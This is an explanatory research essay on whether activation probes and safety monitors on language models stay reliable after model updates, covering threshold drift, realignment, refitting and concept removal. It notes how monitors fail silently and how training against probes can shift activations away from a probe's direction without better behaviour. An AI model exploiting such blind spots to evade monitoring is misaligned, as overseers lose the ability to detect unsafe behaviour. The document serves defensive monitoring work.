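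If removing a direction has only a small effect, that is weak evidence that the unmodified model ignores it, because a model can represent the same concept in several places. In the two-coordinate example, a model that refuses when the sum of the coordinates is above zero makes the right decision 99.8% of the time. Setting the first coordinate to zero lowers this only to 97.7%, even though the unmodified model uses both coordinates equally.

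## Which claim each use of a probe needs

A researcher who wants to know when a model starts to represent truth can fit a new probe at every checkpoint. A company that runs a monitor needs its old probe to keep acceptable error rates after an update. Neither has to show that the model has one permanent direction for the concept. The table lists what each of seven uses requires and a way to test each requirement.

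| Use | What has to hold | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dating when a concept becomes readable | Decodability, beyond what word cues or an untrained model provide | Refitted probes with controls |
| Running an old monitor on a new checkpoint | A stable ranking near the threshold, and a stable threshold | The frozen probe's detection and false-positive rates |
| Comparing a probe's scores between checkpoints | A stable ranking, offset and scale | The frozen probe's scores on unrelated examples |
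| Training a model against a probe | A probe that keeps tracking the behaviour as the activations change | A separate check of the model's outputs |
| Reusing a steering vector | A stable causal effect | Steering the new checkpoint, with random vectors as controls |
| Removing a concept | Knowledge of every direction that reads the concept at the current checkpoint | A new probe fitted after the removal |
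| Calling a direction the model's lasting representation | One vector that reads the concept and has the same effect at every checkpoint, with no equally good rival | A transfer matrix, angles with their ceilings, and steering at each checkpoint |

### Dating a concept and comparing scores

When a concept becomes readable depends on the score required of the probe. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, truth probes fitted with a million labels on OLMo 3 7B had an error of 0.151 at the end of the first pretraining stage and 0.105 at the end of the second. Truth therefore becomes readable in the first stage if the highest error allowed is 0.16, but only in the second if it is 0.12. A study with fewer labels would usually get higher errors and so a later date.

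The date is also weak evidence of what the model can do. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, the model's accuracy on a harder version of the binding task fell from 0.590 to 0.510 during reinforcement learning, while a refitted probe showed no clear trend.

Comparing a probe's scores between checkpoints requires that the same direction keep reading the concept, in addition to the concept staying decodable. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* fine-tunes models on synthetic documents about invented companies and AI systems, then uses a frozen truth probe to test whether the models still separate real things from unrelated made-up ones. It compares training the finished model directly with grafting, which trains the base model and adds the resulting weight change to the finished model.

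A shift or rescaling of the activations can change the probabilities that the probe computes from its scores. The paper acknowledges this risk and tests the probe on unrelated statements, but reports only AUC for them.

The results for two models show why this matters. The gap below is the average probability the probe gives that a real thing is real, minus the average probability it gives that a made-up thing is real.

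| Model | Gap after direct training | Gap after grafting | AUC after direct training | AUC after grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 9.7 points | 18.6 points | 0.656 | 0.775 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.1 points | 20.7 points | 0.887 | 0.916 |

In both models, the gap is nearly twice as large after grafting. The ranking is also much better in Qwen, but the two AUCs are close in Llama, so much of the difference there may come from a change in the offset or scale of the scores. Reporting AUC alongside the average probabilities helps distinguish such a change from better ranking.

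### Training, steering and removal

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses probe scores as a training signal. At each step, the model writes new completions, the probes score their activations, and those scores guide the update. A frozen probe's score can improve because the model behaves better or because its activations have moved away from the probe's direction. The study therefore evaluates behaviour separately and checks whether the unwanted property is still detectable. It also tries updating the probes during training.

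A fixed direction can be useful in training even if it stops reading the concept. Nabi discusses DiRL, a method that computes a direction for reasoning versus memorisation before reinforcement learning and keeps it fixed to guide the model's exploration. Nabi points out that this direction could improve training even if it doesn't match how the model distinguishes the two when training ends.

Steering needs a separate test, because harmfulness directions from late in OLMo 3's pretraining read the concept well in the post-trained models but steered the final model only modestly.

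Removing a concept requires a more accurate direction than reading it does. A common method takes a unit vector u and replaces each activation h with h − (u·h)u. In the earlier rotation example, the class means are at 2u and −2u, so removing u makes the two classes identical and no probe can do better than chance. If training rotates the concept's direction by 30 degrees, a frozen probe along u is still 95.8% accurate. But removing u now leaves the class means 2 sin 30° = 1 from zero, on opposite sides, and a new probe can read the concept with 84.1% accuracy.

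Removing a probe's weight vector can fail to remove the concept, even if the model hasn't been updated. In the earlier example with correlated noise, the best weights were (1, −0.8), although the classes differed only on the first coordinate. A new probe is still 68% accurate after that weight direction is removed. Removing the mean-difference direction, (1, 0), reduces every probe to chance accuracy. A concept with several categories can have several mean-difference directions, all of which must be removed.

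### Calling a direction lasting

The claim that a model has one lasting direction for a concept is the hardest to support, partly because several directions may work equally well at a single checkpoint. In the base model that Nabi studied, the mean-difference and logistic-regression directions had an average cosine of 0.85, which fell to about 0.73 near layer 15. Both had an AUC at or near 1 there, so their scores are no basis for calling either one the model's own direction.

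Nabi also separates the stability of a direction from mechanistic stability, meaning that the same computation continues to produce the distinction. Either the direction or the computation can change without the other, so angles between directions cannot establish mechanistic stability.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* concludes that post-training "stabilizes a probe direction already present at Base". In OLMo 3, however, only the post-trained versions had directions nearly identical to one another. It is safer to conclude that these versions share a direction that partly resembles the base model's.

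### Refitting or realigning the probe

On one view, decodability is enough because a team can always refit or realign the probe. The evidence is fairly strong. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, refitting recovered almost all the lost AUC, and realignment repaired every degraded probe tested without new labels. Refitting may not require new labels either. A harmful request stays harmful after the model changes, so a team that kept its labelled prompts can run them through the new model to refit the probe.

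However, some teams lack the data to retrain the probe. A team may have received the probe from an outside auditor without the training data, or deleted the prompts to protect users' privacy. Old labels may also no longer apply. For example, if the concept is whether the model's own answer is deceptive, the new model's answers need new labels.

Realignment is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the old model and nobody saved its activations. Saving them in advance takes little storage, since 10,000 activations of width 4,096 occupy about 82 megabytes at 16-bit precision.

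A new version may also have a different width or tokeniser. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* excludes the change from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the activations have different widths, so the old probe weights cannot be applied to the new model.

Even successful realignment can leave the monitor with the wrong threshold. The same paper tested two kinds of map on 27 cases, nine from each of three groups of updates, and the AUC stayed acceptable in all of them. But the false-positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with a penalised least-squares map, and in 13 with a rotation. The paper also describes a concurrent study of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B in which realignment sometimes did worse than leaving the probe unchanged.

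So decodability is enough for a team that has the data to repair its old probe and checks the threshold afterwards, though the team still has to find out that the probe needs repair.

### Reusing the probe unchanged

Others argue that reusing a probe unchanged is often good enough. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* supports this for harmful requests, since the frozen probes kept a similar AUC on all eight successor models. Reuse also avoids extracting activations and fitting a new probe for every release.

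But a monitor operates at one threshold, and AUC averages over all of them. If most requests are harmless, even a false-positive rate of 5% can produce more alerts than a team can review, so many teams would want a rate of 1% or lower. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of positives that the probe catches when exactly 1% of negatives score above the threshold. The benchmark reports these median changes across all its updates, including quantization:

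| Monitor | Change in AUC | Change in recall at 1% false positives | Change in recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | −0.024 | −0.100 | −0.087 |
| High stakes | −0.014 | −0.117 | −0.069 |
| Privacy | −0.089 | −0.067 | −0.138 |
| Refusal-compliance | −0.005 | −0.033 | −0.017 |

The high-stakes monitor's AUC fell by only 0.014, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 0.117. The earlier two-class model with equal scatter predicts a drop in recall of about this size. It gives a recall of 75% at the monitor's original median AUC of 0.983, and 62% when the AUC is 0.014 lower. The privacy monitor's AUC fell more but its recall at the 1% rate fell less, probably because its recall was lower to begin with. At its original AUC of 0.848, the two-class model gives a recall of only 19%.

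These figures are rough because most of the test sets have about 150 negatives, so the 1% threshold depends on the one or two that score highest. The high-stakes prompts are also synthetic. But recall at a fixed false-positive rate already allows for a new threshold on the updated model, so moving the threshold cannot recover the loss.

A monitor that keeps its old threshold after a model update can also have a different false-positive rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate and left them unchanged in 18 tests on released models. The rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. None of these probes counted as degraded under the benchmark's AUC criteria. The table shows five of the tests.

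| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to Instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| OLMo 2 7B, DPO to Instruct | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

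In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is slightly higher because the paper averages the ratios from many random splits.) The probe caught more harmful prompts only because it flagged more of everything. With the threshold reset to give a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, less than before the update.

The second row is more dangerous. The monitor missed most harmful prompts but also raised far fewer false alarms, so an operator might think it had improved.

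A team can detect most threshold failures without new labels by running its stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many the probe flags. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this method detected 93.6% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly found no failure in 88.6% of the others. A rule based on the benchmark's AUC criteria detected only 1.9% of the failures. Reusing a probe unchanged can therefore be a reasonable default, but only after the team has checked it at the monitor's own threshold.

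### Measuring stability for each model and concept

Nabi argues that researchers should measure a direction's stability instead of assuming it. Knowing which training method was used is a poor substitute for measuring. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* left reinforcement learning out of its main test because the available checkpoints had barely changed. Activations for the same prompt before and after training had cosines of at least 0.9998. In Nabi's comparison, which also involved reinforcement learning, the average cosine in the last layer was 0.49. The models and checkpoints differed in other ways, but a general rule about how much reinforcement learning changes activations would have been wrong for at least one of them.

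Results for one update do not carry over to the next update to the same model either. In OLMo 2, the false-positive rate rose almost sixfold from the base model to the SFT model but hardly changed in the two later steps. Part of the rise may come from the input format, because the base model received plain text and the SFT model received prompts in a chat template. The evaluation-awareness directions also changed mainly at this stage, so the move from a base model to its first fine-tuned version warrants the most thorough testing.

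Testing every combination of model, concept and layer takes time. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning and making only spot checks after quantization. When only 30% of the probes could be checked, choosing them by the paper's risk predictions found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than other ways of choosing did. The paper recommends using such predictions to decide what to test first, not as a substitute for testing.

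Measurement is the best default for a monitor because the basic check only requires running stored prompts through the new model once. It matters less to a researcher who refits probes at every checkpoint and only wants to know whether the concept is readable.

### A worked decision

Suppose a team has a probe for harmful requests and a newer checkpoint of the same model. The team wants a false-positive rate of 1% and needs to catch at least 65% of harmful requests. It has kept its labelled prompts, a separate set of harmless prompts for choosing the threshold, and the old model's activations on some unlabelled texts.

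On the old model, harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. A threshold of 2.33 gives the required false-positive rate and catches 75% of harmful requests. The update raises every harmless score by 1 and shrinks the distance between the classes to 2.6. The team then tries four options in order of cost, with these invented results:

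| Option | False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, old threshold | 9.2% | 89.9% |
| Frozen probe, new threshold | 1% | 60.8% |
| Realigned probe, new threshold | 1% | 71.7% |
| Refitted probe, new threshold | 1% | 78.1% |

In the test of the frozen probe, the AUC falls only from 0.983 to 0.967, but the false-positive rate is nine times too high. If both error rates had met the standard, the team could have claimed that the same weights and threshold work at these two checkpoints on this kind of data. That result still would not have shown that the best-fitting direction had stayed the same, or that the direction had kept its effect on behaviour.

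The team **recalibrates the threshold** on the harmless prompts and measures the result on the separate test set. The probe then catches only 60.8% of harmful requests. If it had caught 65%, the team could have said that the old direction still ranks requests well enough but needs a new threshold.

This step is unreliable with small samples. If the true false-positive rate is 1%, a sample of 1,000 harmless prompts will usually produce between 4 and 16 false alarms. The prompts should also resemble the harmless requests that the monitor will receive. Unlabelled traffic is a risky substitute because its share of harmful prompts can change. In one test in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, that share rose from 1% to 5% during the update. Matching the old flag rate then set the threshold too high, and the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31%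 of its target.

The team realigns the old probe and sets its threshold again. The repaired probe catches 71.7% of harmful requests, so the team can deploy it. The team can claim that the concept is still decodable and that a linear map connects the two checkpoints well enough for this probe, but not that the old direction survived.

**Refit.** If realignment had failed, or if there were no old activations, the team would have fitted a new probe to the labelled prompts. Success would show that the concept is decodable at the new checkpoint and, together with the frozen probe's failure, that the old vector no longer meets the standard. Another vector could still work at both checkpoints. To look for one, for example because both versions will stay in use, the team can fit a pooled probe and test it on each version separately.

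If the refitted probe also does not meet the standard, the team can say only that this kind of probe, at this layer and with this much data, does not read the concept well enough. Before concluding that the model has lost the information, the team should try more labels, other layers and token positions, and a nonlinear probe. Until one of these works, the team needs a different monitor for the new checkpoint, such as a classifier that reads the text.
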